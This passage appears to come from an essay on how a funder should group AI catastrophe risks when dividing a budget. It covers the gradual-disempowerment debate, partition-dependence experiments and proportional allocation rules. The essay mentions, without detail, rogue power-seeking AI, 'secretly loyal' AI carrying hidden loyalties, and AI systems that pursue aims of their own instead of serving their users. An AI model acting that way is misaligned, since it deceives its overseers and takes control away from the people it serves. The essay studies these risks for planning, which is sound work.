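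The political part is similar. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may stop serving them, which leaves power with officials, executives and owners of capital. Davidson finds it hard to see how those people would lose power too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and if alignment works, the people running them can have truthful AI advisers who warn them of what is coming. Davidson guesses that it is about ten times less likely that humans will all lose power despite solved alignment than that there will be extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

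In a comment on the notes, Kulveit questions whether the people at the top control their institutions. Kulveit expects AI systems that work for a state or large company to serve the institution rather than its leaders, who are often closer to being its servants. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say over how the government uses it. Humans might likewise remain the formal owners of an economy they cannot direct.

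Another commenter replied that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI in France. By this account, the history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Davidson asks why leaders would not see their disempowerment coming and change the AI systems' goals.

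Competition might stop a group from keeping control of its AI. Suppose one group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If that condition slows the rival down, the first group may win, even though its own people have lost control. Sceptics answer that a well-aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gains, with almost no disadvantage. They accept that making AI trustworthy enough might mean a delay, but a group can survive one delay. A delay with every new generation of AI would be much more dangerous, and the two sides disagree about which to expect.

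Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit says that if "aligned" means doing roughly what the developer wants and approves of, gradual disempowerment does not depend on misalignment. If it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, gradual disempowerment is almost automatically a kind of misalignment. Davidson welcomed the clarification, but even under the first definition he is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Choosing a definition cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about the world.

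Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they serve their users only partly and put the rest of their effort into aims of their own. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control, and distrust between countries prevents an agreement to stop. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, though still less plausible than a deliberate seizure of power by AI or humans. By contrast, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if AI is successfully aligned to its users and developers.

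*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI system with the correct goal of promoting human welfare could rationally bring about a similar loss of real authority. A category for "people slowly lose control" would include this case, but a category for "competition pushes people aside" would not.

A funder persuaded by Davidson might change its budget for either of two reasons. It might decide that the version of gradual disempowerment in which nobody keeps power is very unlikely. If that version is as bad as rogue AI, which has a weight of 35, but a tenth as likely, its weight should be 3.5. The gradual disempowerment pathway has a weight of 20, so some money should probably move. Or the funder might only decide to use "misalignment" in the wider sense. The pathway would then go under another heading, and its money should stay the same.

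### Choosing a category for gradual disempowerment

Asking who ends up with power does not settle the matter, because the answer is a small group if Davidson is right, which favours concentration, but no human if Kulveit is right. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Hadshar notes that some people see both human and AI takeovers as forms of power concentration, which would put even rogue AI in that category.

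The cause of the failure is clearer if the AI systems do what their developers want. Competition among institutions is then the main cause, and the failure can happen without a rogue system or an ambitious leader. If the systems are only partly aligned, as in Davidson's strongest version, misalignment and competition both cause it.

The best reason to give gradual disempowerment its own budget line is that little of the work proposed to prevent it would stop a rogue AI or a coup. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also propose research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values in a whole society of people and AI systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so at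 first there might be little worth funding besides research. Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help them respond.

Work to prevent gradual disempowerment could still overlap with work on power concentration. Hadshar treats gradual disempowerment as one of several routes to extreme concentration, and says people often work on interventions that address only one route. Public information about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help address all the routes.

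80,000 Hours has already changed its list in ways that resemble the move from carving A to carving B. From 2016, its entry on risks from AI was mainly about misaligned systems. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new entry near the top on AI-enabled power grabs and discussed secret loyalties there. The new entry overlapped with an older one on stable totalitarianism, which 80,000 Hours had listed only as an emerging challenge. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much risk power grabs added, since they might not be a big additional problem if people dealt with the other issues on the list.

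The current menu on 80,000 Hours' website lists power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration as core problems, and gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse as emerging priorities. These four entries correspond closely to carving B's four categories, although the site ranks them for people choosing careers and does not give them equal importance. Hadshar's account also treats gradual disempowerment as a route to one of the other entries, but a budget could put it in only one of those two places.

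Funders' headings offer less guidance. Coefficient Giving's headings describe activities, so they do not show whether a grant for gradual disempowerment would count as misalignment or concentration. A Coefficient employee replied to Hadshar's post by inviting people with plans to work on power concentration to apply for career transition funding. Such a grant might help to prevent a coup, but the funder's accounts would list it as a grant for changing careers.

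### What the two decisions do to the money

Suppose the funder in the $100m example starts with carving A and gives each category an equal share. The funder first moves secretly loyal AI from misalignment to concentration, then gives gradual disempowerment its own budget line.

| Pathway | Carving A | After moving secretly loyal AI | After the new line (carving B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | $11.1m | $16.7m | $25.0m |
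| Secretly loyal AI | $11.1m | $16.7m | $12.5m |
| Open seizure of power | $33.3m | $16.7m | $12.5m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | $33.3m | $33.3m | $25.0m |
| Gradual disempowerment | $11.1m | $16.7m | $25.0m |

The first decision increases funding for rogue AI by half and cuts funding for open seizure by half. Gradual disempowerment also gains $5.6m, although the decision was not about that category.

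The second decision raises rogue AI's money again, this time partly at the expense of misuse, because the new line shrinks every category's share.

A funder might make the first change because it now takes power concentration more seriously. But under carving A, the two pathways in which people use AI to seize power had $44.4m between them. That falls to $33.3m after the first decision and $25m after the second, so the funder has given secret loyalties a more suitable heading but cut the money for preventing seizures of power by almost half.

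Other defensible placements move the money differently. If the funder had put secretly loyal AI under misuse in the first step, funding for work on rogue AI would still have risen to $16.7m, but work on criminals and terrorists, rather than work on open seizure, would have lost $16.7m. If the funder had then accepted Davidson's view and put gradual disempowerment under concentration, work on rogue AI would have received the whole $33.3m misalignment line, doubling its funding.

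Equal shares also give each team a reason to argue that doubtful cases belong to another team. A misalignment team that wants more money for rogue AI would benefit from handing off both secret loyalties and gradual disempowerment. The concentration team would benefit from refusing them, even if it has the best staff for the work.

How much of the change each decision caused also depends on which the funder makes first. If the funder creates the new line first, rogue AI rises only from $11.1m to $12.5m. Moving secretly loyal AI then raises it to $25m. The final budget is the same in either order, but the move now accounts for $12.5m of rogue AI's gain instead of $5.6m. A board that wants to know why the money changed should therefore compare the first and last budgets pathway by pathway.

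Equal shares ignore the weights, so a funder that agreed with Davidson and cut the weight of gradual disempowerment from 20 to 3.5 would still give that pathway $25m under carving B. Dividing the money in proportion to weight would reduce that amount, and moving the headings alone would no longer change what any pathway received.

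## Setting the weights: how grouping shifts people's judgements

If funders divide money in proportion to weights, changing the headings leaves the division the same only if the weights also stay the same. Funders usually get their weights by asking people, whose answers can change with how the risks are grouped, an effect called partition dependence. The effect is much stronger in some tasks than in others.

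### Starting from equal shares

The leading explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share, then adjust too little for the differences they know about. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, call this equal split an "ignorance prior" because someone who knew nothing about the items would have no reason to favour any of them.

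In one experiment, business students judged where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. Most knew a fair amount about the NASDAQ index and nothing about the Jakarta one. Each student saw four ranges of closing values. For some, "4,000 or below" was a single range, and for others it was split into three. For Jakarta, the median probability given to a close at 4,000 or below was 25% in the first group and 75% in the second, exactly what students would get by dividing the probability equally among the four ranges. For NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

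A weighted average gives a rough measure of this pull towards equal shares. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model, which combines a person's support for an event with a prior belief. In terms of weights, it looks like this:

$$\text{judged weight} = \lambda \times \text{equal share} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{considered weight}$$

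The considered weight is what the person would say if the list had no influence, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (the person gives their considered weight) to 1 (the person gives equal shares). Dividing the change in people's answers by the change in the equal share gives an estimate of $\lambda$. The Jakarta answers rose by 50 points when the equal share rose by 50, so the estimate is 1. For NASDAQ it is 0.5. These estimates are crude because they come from comparing medians from different groups of students.

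Grouping also shifts experts' judgements. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study methods for making decisions under uncertainty, how large the society would be in five years. The median probability they gave to it having more than 1,000 members was 12% when one of the five ranges covered that outcome, and 27% when it was split into four of the five. That makes $\lambda$ about 0.25, lower than for the students but well above zero.

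Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, whose review gives these figures, also describe an experiment in which people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. More repetitions at a slower pace weakened the pull significantly but did not remove it. People who set weights for AI catastrophes cannot learn this way, because there is no series of past catastrophes to observe.

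### Dividing money

Fox, Ratner and Lieb tested the effect on several kinds of division. In one experiment, participants imagined dividing an estate among six grandchildren, two from one son's family and four from another's. Of the participants who divided the money directly among the grandchildren, 8.5% gave the two families equal totals, compared with 25% of those who first divided it between the families. Most people in both groups still treated the six grandchildren alike, so the extra step swayed only a minority. Neither answer is clearly a mistake, since people disagree about whether fairness applies to families or to individuals.

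A charity experiment produced a bigger shift. Participants who divided hypothetical donations among five funds in a single list gave an average of 21% to the only international fund. When the four local funds were grouped under one heading, the international fund got 55%. It would have received 20% from an equal split among the five funds and 50% from an equal split between local and international.

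Langer and Fox found something similar with retirement savings. They told MBA students that one firm offered two of three investments and another firm offered the third, and asked them to divide their savings between the firms before choosing investments. The median student put 38% into real estate when it was the only investment at its firm, but 20% or 24% when it shared a firm with bonds or stocks. A funder asks its staff to do much the same thing when it has them divide a budget among categories first, and then among the pathways within each category.

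The best-tested example comes from a financial aid experiment by Fox, Ratner and Lieb. Graduate students divided a university's aid budget among six brackets of family income. In one version, five of the brackets were at or below $75,000, and in the other only one was. The researchers explained that the brackets were arbitrary and that participants could give any of them 0% or 100%.

In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated this with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where aid policy had been hotly debated. They thought strong opinions might weaken the effect. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both lists side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which one they filled in.

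| Experiment | Aid to families at or below $75,000 when they had five brackets | Aid to the same families when they had one bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, for comparison | 83% | 17% |
| Fox, Ratner and Lieb | 96% | 48% |
| Xing and colleagues, one list shown | 95% | 49% |
| Xing and colleagues, both lists shown | 93% | 52% |

Participants cared about need, and gave the most to the poorest bracket in every version. But the same families got about half as much when they were grouped into one bracket instead of five. The effect was about as large for participants who could see both lists. They had little reason to guess that most applicants were poor, as someone who saw only the list with five low brackets might reasonably have done. Telling advisers that the categories are arbitrary is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

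### Larger replications, and groupings that made no difference

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the experiments by Fox, Ratner and Lieb with 607 Americans recruited online. Peer Community in Registered Reports approved the plan before anyone had collected data (*Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence*, 2022), which makes it harder for researchers to adjust their analysis to suit the results. The effects appeared again but were smaller. In the financial-aid experiment, the gap between the groups was 2.1 standard deviations, down from 3.5 in the original, and in the charity experiment it was 0.4, down from 1.3.

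Leonardo Cohen, one of the plan's reviewers, suspected that the original statistical test exaggerated the financial-aid result. Cohen also worried that participants would misread the charity question because their percentages had to add up to 100 twice, first across the main groups and then across the funds within one group.

In the third experiment, people chose three bottles of wine from six, which the researchers had grouped either by grape or by region. In the original study, the grouping affected people's choices less if they had bought more wine. Li also found the grouping effect, but no sign that experience reduced it. Li's result weakens the case that experienced grant-makers would resist the effect, although, as Cohen pointed out, the number of bottles someone has bought is a poor measure of expertise. The stock-index results still suggest that knowledge reduces the effect.

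Professional training does not remove the effect either. *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which primary-care providers chose treatments for patients in written cases. They chose aggressive treatments more often when the menu listed those treatments individually than when it grouped them in one row.

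Some groupings seem to make no difference. Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported that people were about 50% more likely to take a kind of candy if it had its own bowl. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tested 300 participants across three experiments, one of which closely matched the original method. They found no effect in adults and no clear effect in children.

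Williams and colleagues found a similar result when they asked 80 adults to share 12 food tokens fairly among four zoo animals. Two animals had their own boxes and the other two shared one. Dividing the tokens equally among the animals would put a total of six in the two single-animal boxes, while dividing them equally among the boxes would put eight there. The adults put in an average of 6.2, which was not reliably different from six. However, children favoured the single-animal boxes in a version with five tokens.

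The adults may have ignored the boxes because they could see the animals and work out what was fair to each. If so, showing advisers the pathways inside each category should reduce the effect of the grouping. It probably wouldn't remove the effect, since grouping still influenced the people choosing wine, who could also see every bottle.

### Probabilities and missing causes

Psychologists noticed a related problem in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system might fail. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge the probabilities of various causes of a car failing to start. When the researchers removed some causes from the tree, so that they fell under "all other causes", only part of their probability went to that category. The rest went to the causes still on the tree. This happened with both novices and experts.

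The same error could occur with a list of AI risks. If a funder used an "other" line for risks outside the five pathways, advisers would probably give it too little weight and the named pathways too much.

The number of separate judgements people make seems to affect their totals in itself. The usual explanation was that people forget causes they cannot see. Fox and Clemen tested this by asking for the probability that a business school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within the question did not raise people's answers, but giving each school its own line raised the total. These schools are obvious candidates, so a better reminder is unlikely to explain the increase.

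According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and others developed, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Reminding people of an event's parts by listing them, known as unpacking, often makes the event seem more likely. For example, people tend to think "rain or sleet or snow or hail" in Chicago on a given day is more probable than "precipitation". In another study, people would pay more for insurance that covered hospitalisation "for any accident or disease" than for insurance that covered it "for any reason", though the second policy covers at least as much. Unpacking does not always have this effect, and listing unusual examples can make an event seem less likely.

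Even a change of wording can suggest a different list of possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, asked 603 Americans about next week's weather. Participants gave a median probability of about 24% that Sunday would be hotter than every other day, but 15% that the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), and the second suggests seven (one for each day). Most of the effects in this replication were smaller than in the original study, and the financial questions showed no reliable effect. A funder should still avoid asking one adviser whether misuse will cause the next catastrophe and another which of five pathways will cause it.

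### Ratings of importance

Some funders score risks on several attributes, such as severity and how neglected a risk is, and then weight the attributes. When people weight attributes, partition dependence is called *splitting bias*. In an experiment by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), business students weighted the attributes of hypothetical jobs. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group, who saw it divided into the stability of the firm and their own security within it, gave the parts 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. Most students gave their top attribute more than three times the weight of their bottom one, so they were not treating all attributes alike.

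A funder that split "severity" into "deaths" and "permanent loss of human control" might give severity more total weight without meaning to. This would favour the pathways that score highest on severity.

Equal shares may not be the only reason. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* proposes that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank attributes, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. Suppose an adviser ranks misalignment above misuse and misuse above concentration, and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points. Scaled to add up to 100, the weights are 50, 33 and 17. If the funder splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological attacks, the adviser might give the four lines 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The total weight of misuse then rises from 33 to 50, although the adviser's ranking has not changed. Asking how many times as important one risk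 is as another should help.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages across large groups cannot show whether any particular person is biased, and that averages tend towards even weights anyway. If one adviser gives three risks weights of 70, 20 and 10 and another gives them 10, 20 and 70, the averages are 40, 20 and 40. These are more even than either adviser's weights, so an even average does not prove bias. But if every adviser's weights for the parts of a category added up to their weight for the whole, the averages would add up too. If one group weights the whole category and a similar group weights its parts, a gap between their averages therefore suggests that at least some people are inconsistent. Asking each person to do both would show which people are.

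### Companies and savers

Companies also seem to divide capital too evenly. In 1999, Scharfstein studied 165 conglomerates and found that they invested too little in strong divisions and too much in weak ones, compared with independent firms in the same industries. The pattern was weaker where managers owned more of the company. Those managers had more to lose from a bad division, so part of the explanation may be office politics rather than faulty judgement.

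In an early experiment by Bardolet and colleagues, executive MBA students divided the capital of a hypothetical firm with three product divisions. One division had three regional subdivisions, another had two, and health care had only one. The median share for health care was 33% when participants divided the money among the three divisions and 20% when they divided it among the six subdivisions. Office politics cannot explain this difference, because the firm was hypothetical. By the formula above, $\lambda$ was about 0.8.

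Real savings show a similar pattern. Benartzi and Thaler studied 170 American retirement plans in which 62% of the available funds were stock funds, and found that nearly 62% of the money was in stocks. Plans with a higher proportion of stock funds also had more of their money in stocks. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because an employer might offer more stock funds if its employees want them. Huberman and Jiang later found that when a plan has too many funds, people stop spreading their money evenly and concentrate it in a few relatively safe ones. An adviser given all 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository might also ignore most of the list.

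### What the pull could do to the $100m budget

None of these experiments covered AI risks or tested language models, so we can only guess how large the effect on an AI funder's weights would be. The decision analysts' $\lambda$ of 0.25 is a fairly cautious guess, because they were experts answering a question about their own society.

Suppose an adviser's considered weights are those in the $100m example. The adviser first weighs the categories and then divides each category's weight among its pathways, and the same pull applies at each step. Under carving A, open seizure of power is the only pathway in its category, so its judged weight is 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.75 × 15, or 19.6. The table gives the results for all five pathways.

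| Pathway | Considered weight | Judged weight under carving A | Judged weight under carving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 35 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Secretly loyal AI | 10 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Open seizure of power | 15 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | 20 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20 | 17.9 | 21.3 |

If the funder then divides the $100m strictly by weight, open seizure gets $19.6m under A and $14.4m under B. The $5.2m difference is a quarter of the $20.8m drop under equal shares, but it could still pay for several grants. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, as for the students judging NASDAQ, the difference would be $10.4m.

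A funder that gets weights from a language model would need to check for the same problem. It could easily do this by asking the model about each way of grouping the risks many times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

### When a longer list improves the weights

A shift in the weights can correct an omission, just as a fuller fault tree can remind a mechanic to check the battery. An adviser who had thought of coups only as something soldiers do might give concentration more weight after seeing a separate line for coups carried out with obedient military AI. Going back to the shorter list would discard what the adviser had learned.

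Advisers may also treat the list itself as evidence. If specialists drew it up so that each line covered a risk of roughly equal importance, equal shares would be a sensible place to start. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb doubt that this accounts for most of the effect in experiments, because the effect persists when people have real money at stake or know that the categories are arbitrary. But an adviser at a funder has more reason than an experimental subject to assume that the headings are informative. If the funder chose the headings according to which team had room for another project, it should tell its advisers.

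One way to separate learning from partition dependence is to have advisers weight the shorter list again afterwards. Suppose an adviser gives concentration a weight of 15 as a single line and a total of 25 when it is split in two. If the adviser has learned something, they should now give the single line a weight close to 25 and be able to describe what they had overlooked. If the weight drops back to 15, the number of lines probably caused the difference.

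A list can also cover some risks in more detail than others. If a funder spells out four kinds of misuse but gives misalignment only one line, advisers will notice omissions only in misuse. Even if those omissions are real, the weights will lean towards misuse until the funder examines misalignment in the same detail.

### Asking for weights twice

The experiments suggest asking about pathways first, asking again with a different grouping, and making the answers agree. A funder could do this in five steps:

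1. Describe each pathway in a few sentences, and let advisers propose any that are missing before they give numbers.
2. Ask each adviser separately to divide 100 points of expected harm among the pathways.
3. A week or so later, ask the same advisers to divide 100 points among a set of categories, without looking at their earlier answers.
4. Add up each adviser's pathway weights by category, and compare the sums with the second set of answers.
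5. Ask the adviser to explain any large gap and revise one or both answers until the sums agree.

The funder then keeps the agreed pathway weights, whatever the headings, and adds them up to get each category's weight.

Suppose an adviser gives rogue AI 31 points, secretly loyal AI 13, open seizure 16, misuse 20 and gradual disempowerment 20. Later, when asked about the categories of carving A, the adviser gives misalignment 57, misuse 23 and concentration 20. But the three pathways that A puts under misalignment (rogue AI, secretly loyal AI and gradual disempowerment) add up to 64, seven more than the adviser gave misalignment directly. The adviser might say that 57 was a hasty answer, or might realise that 13 is too much for secretly loyal AI.

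The formula can help identify which answer is less reliable. Misalignment's equal share was 60 in the pathway question, where it had three of the five lines, and 33.3 in the category question. Between the two questions, its equal share fell by 26.7 points and its judged weight fell by 7, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.26 and a considered weight of about 65. The pathway answer of 64 is close to this, so it is probably the better one. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a fuller correction on the same principle, using weights from employees of an electric utility. With only two answers from one person, ordinary inconsistency could easily produce a gap of a few points, so the calculation is better used to start a conversation than to replace the adviser's judgement.

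The second grouping has to differ enough from the first to reveal a problem. If a category contains two of the five pathways and is also one of two or three categories in the second question, its equal share barely changes, so the answers could agree even if the pull toward equal shares is strong. The funder should choose a grouping that changes the equal shares of the categories it is most unsure about.

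People asked to weight individual pathways still lean towards equal shares, so they will tend to give small pathways too much weight and large ones too little. This bias is the same however the funder later groups the pathways, but it depends on how the pathways were divided at the start. Splitting misuse into cyberattacks and biological attacks before asking for any weights would probably raise the total for misuse. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper estimates also depend on how the possibilities are divided.

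Advisers should give weights as proportions of expected harm rather than as dollars, because people also tend to divide evenly in whatever unit they are shown. In another experiment by Langer and Fox, most participants preferred a portfolio with equal dollars in two companies when they saw the amounts in dollars, and one with equal numbers of shares when they saw the amounts in shares. An adviser who thinks in grants might likewise give each category the same number of grants, although one grant can be a hundred times the size of another.

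Finally, the funder can show advisers several complete sets of weights and ask which comes closest to their view. Weber and colleagues found somewhat less splitting bias with methods that derive weights from judgements about whole options. Benartzi and Thaler found that people put 56% of their savings into stocks when dividing money between two funds, but 75% when choosing among ready-made mixtures. This does not show that 75% was right. An adviser who divides the points almost evenly, but then prefers a set with half the weight on rogue AI, needs to resolve the discrepancy before the funder uses either answer.

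## Which rules survive splitting and merging

A funder whose advisers have made their weights consistent still needs a rule to turn those weights into funding amounts. Most of the obvious rules divide the budget differently when somebody splits a category.

### Four rules and one split

Under carving B, misalignment contains only rogue AI and has a weight of 35. Concentration has 25 (10 for secretly loyal AI and 15 for open seizure), and misuse and gradual disempowerment have 20 each. Suppose the funder splits misalignment into two categories, one for a single rogue system and one for many systems acting together, and the advisers give each 17.5. Nothing else in carving B changes. Because rogue AI was the only pathway in its category, the split divides the pathway itself. A rule survives this split if the two halves together get what rogue AI got before.

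Here are four rules the funder might use:

- Equal shares divides the money as in the earlier examples, without using the weights.
- Everything to the heaviest gives the whole $100m to the category with the largest weight.
- A minimum share gives every category $10m and divides the rest in proportion to weight.
- Proportional shares gives every category the same percentage of the money as it has of the weight.

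Under the last three rules, each pathway gets a share of its category's money in proportion to its weight. Each cell in the table shows a pathway's money before and after the split.

| Pathway | Equal shares | Everything to the heaviest | Minimum share | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI, both types | $25m → $40m | $100m → $0 | $31m → $37.5m | $35m → $35m |
| Secretly loyal AI | $12.5m → $10m | $0 → $40m | $10m → $9m | $10m → $10m |
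| Open seizure of power | $12.5m → $10m | $0 → $60m | $15m → $13.5m | $15m → $15m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | $25m → $20m | $0 → $0 | $22m → $20m | $20m → $20m |
| Gradual disempowerment | $25m → $20m | $0 → $0 | $22m → $20m | $20m → $20m |

Only proportional shares leaves every pathway's money unchanged when rogue AI is split into two lines. Equal shares gives rogue AI another $15m because it now has two of the five lines. Under the minimum share, the new line gets its own $10m minimum, so rogue AI also gains, but by a smaller amount.

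Giving the whole budget to the category with the highest weight produces the strangest result. When rogue AI is split in two, each half has a lower weight than concentration, so all the money moves to concentration, which contains the two pathways with the lowest weights. Few funders would spend a whole budget this way, but a funder that picks a single priority area for a new programme is applying this rule to that programme's money.

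Some funders might prefer a minimum that applies only when a category would otherwise fall below it. Such a minimum can have no effect for years. With a minimum of $20m, each category in carving B gets its proportional share, because none of those shares is below $20m. After the split there are five categories, and five minimums of $20m use up the whole budget, so the funder moves from proportional to equal shares without changing its rule.

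A maximum share has a similar weakness, because splitting a category gets around the limit. Using the weights in a smoother way does not help either. A funder that wanted to concentrate on the biggest risks might divide the money in proportion to the square of each weight. Misalignment would then get $46.2m before the split, but its two halves would get $30.1m in total.

### Why only proportional shares pass

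To see why, write the weights as fractions that add up to 1, and let $f(w)$ be the fraction of the budget that goes to a category of weight $w$. Assume for now that a category's share depends only on its own weight. If the funder splits a category of weight $a+b$ into categories of weight $a$ and $b$, the two new categories must together get what the old one got:

$$f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, which Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, solves step by step in a lecture on combining probabilities. For a budget, the argument goes like this:

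1. A single category with all the weight gets the whole budget, so $f(1) = 1$.
2. Split that category into $m$ equal parts. The parts get equal amounts that add up to the whole, so $f(1/m) = 1/m$.
3. Merge $k$ of those parts. The merged category gets the sum of their shares, so $f(k/m) = k/m$. Rogue AI's weight is 35 hundredths, for instance, so it gets 35 hundredths of the money.
4. If no category can get a negative share, then $f(a+b)$ is at least as large as $f(a)$, so a heavier category never gets less than a lighter one.
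5. A weight that is not an exact fraction, such as $1/\sqrt{2}$, lies between fractions that are as close to it as we like. By step 4, its share lies between theirs, so it also equals its weight.

Therefore $f(w) = w$ for every weight. The first three steps already cover any weight an adviser could write as a whole number or a decimal.

It is also easy to check that proportional shares always pass. Suppose a pathway of weight $w$ belongs to a category of total weight $W$. The category gets $W$ of the budget and the pathway gets $w/W$ of the category's money, so the pathway receives

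$$\$100\text{m} \times W \times \frac{w}{W} = \$100\text{m} \times w.$$

The category's weight cancels out. It makes no difference which other pathways are in the category or how many categories there are.

### Looking at the whole list

The most questionable assumption is that a category's share depends only on its own weight. Under equal shares, it depends on the number of categories, and under the heaviest-category rule, it depends on the weights of the others. A rule based on the whole list might still survive splitting.

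If merging categories never changes how a rule divides the budget, and the rule treats categories of the same weight alike, then a category's share can depend only on its own weight. For example, if misuse has a weight of 20 out of 100, all the other categories can be merged into one with a weight of 80. The merger doesn't change misuse's share, so misuse must get what it would get in a budget with just two categories, weighted 20 and 80. The same is true of every list in which misuse has a weight of 20, however the other 80 is divided.

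Economists reached this result by studying how to divide what is left when a bankrupt firm cannot pay all its creditors. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of such problems to Barry O'Neill's 1982 article, which first appeared as a working paper, *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980). A creditor might try to get more by splitting a claim among several dummy creditors, or two creditors might try to get more by merging their claims. O'Neill proved that, under some further conditions, dividing the money in proportion to the claims is the only rule that makes both tactics useless.

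Later economists showed that most of those conditions were unnecessary. When there are at least three potential claimants, the version in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) needs only three conditions. The rule must pay out the whole sum, no pair of claimants can change their total by merging or splitting, and the rule must satisfy a very weak condition that excludes wildly erratic awards.

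Ju and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm that has 6 units of money and owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule makes the payments as equal as possible without giving anyone more than their claim, so the creditors get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. But if the second creditor first transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The first two creditors together then get 4 instead of 3.5. Proportional payments would give them a total of about 3.43 with or without the transfer.

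Another old rule, and a natural way to cut a budget, is to take the same amount off every claim. Suppose the teams for carving B's four categories ask for $70m, $50m, $40m and $40m, twice their proportional shares, and the funder has $100m. It cuts each request by $25m, leaving misalignment with $45m. If the misalignment team had instead submitted two requests of $35m, each of the five requests would have lost $20m, and its total would have been only $30m. Teams therefore have a reason to merge their categories under equal cuts, rather than split them as they would under equal shares.

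### Relaxing the other assumptions

The proof also assumes that the rule treats all categories alike. A funder might instead reserve $10m for a particular pathway, such as gradual disempowerment, and divide the other $90m by weight, giving that pathway $28m in total. This is carving-invariant as long as the reserved money stays with the pathway when it moves to another heading. A minimum for every *category* is not carving-invariant, because each new heading adds another minimum to fund.

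This exception shows why it matters that the pathways stay fixed. A funder could ignore categories and give each of the five pathways $20m. Moving pathways between categories would then change nothing, but the division would still depend on how the pathways are listed. Splitting rogue AI into two pathways, for example, would raise its total to $33.3m.

Ju and colleagues also study a weaker test, in which a fixed number of claimants can only transfer claims to one another. More rules pass it, including equal shares and mixtures of equal and proportional shares. But under equal shares, moving secretly loyal AI to another category changed what individual pathways received, so a funder needs the stricter test.

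Other assumptions matter less, or matter only in particular cases:

- If the funder keeps some money in reserve, $f(1)$ is less than 1, but the categories still share the rest in proportion to weight. The funder must decide the size of the reserve without looking at the number of categories.
- If negative shares were possible, mathematicians could construct bizarre rules that satisfy the equation without being proportional. Even those rules give proportional shares for every weight that is an exact fraction of the total.
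- If there could never be more than two categories, the funder could give the heavier one more than its weight, such as 80% of the money for 65% of the weight. The rule would fail as soon as somebody added a third category.
- If grants must be in whole units, proportional shares may be impossible. A funder that rounds to the nearest $5m would give rogue AI $35m as one category, but either $30m or $40m as two categories of $17.5m, depending on which way it rounds them.

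Ju and colleagues show that when each category has more than one number, the funder can calculate proportional shares for each number separately and take a weighted average. It might divide 70% of the budget by expected harm and 30% by the cost of the projects that are ready to start. If rogue AI had 35% of the harm and 50% of the project costs, it would get $39.5m of a $100m budget, however many categories it was split into. For both quantities, the figure for a merged category has to equal the sum of the figures for its parts, which rules out most scores. If misuse scores 8 out of 10 for being neglected, cyberattacks and biological attacks might each score 8 too, so splitting misuse into those two categories would double its total.

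### Clones in elections

The heaviest-category rule fails in a way familiar from elections. A party's only candidate wins with 35% of the vote against three rivals with 25%, 20% and 20%. If the party instead runs two similar candidates and its supporters divide evenly between them, each gets 17.5% and the rival with 25% wins.

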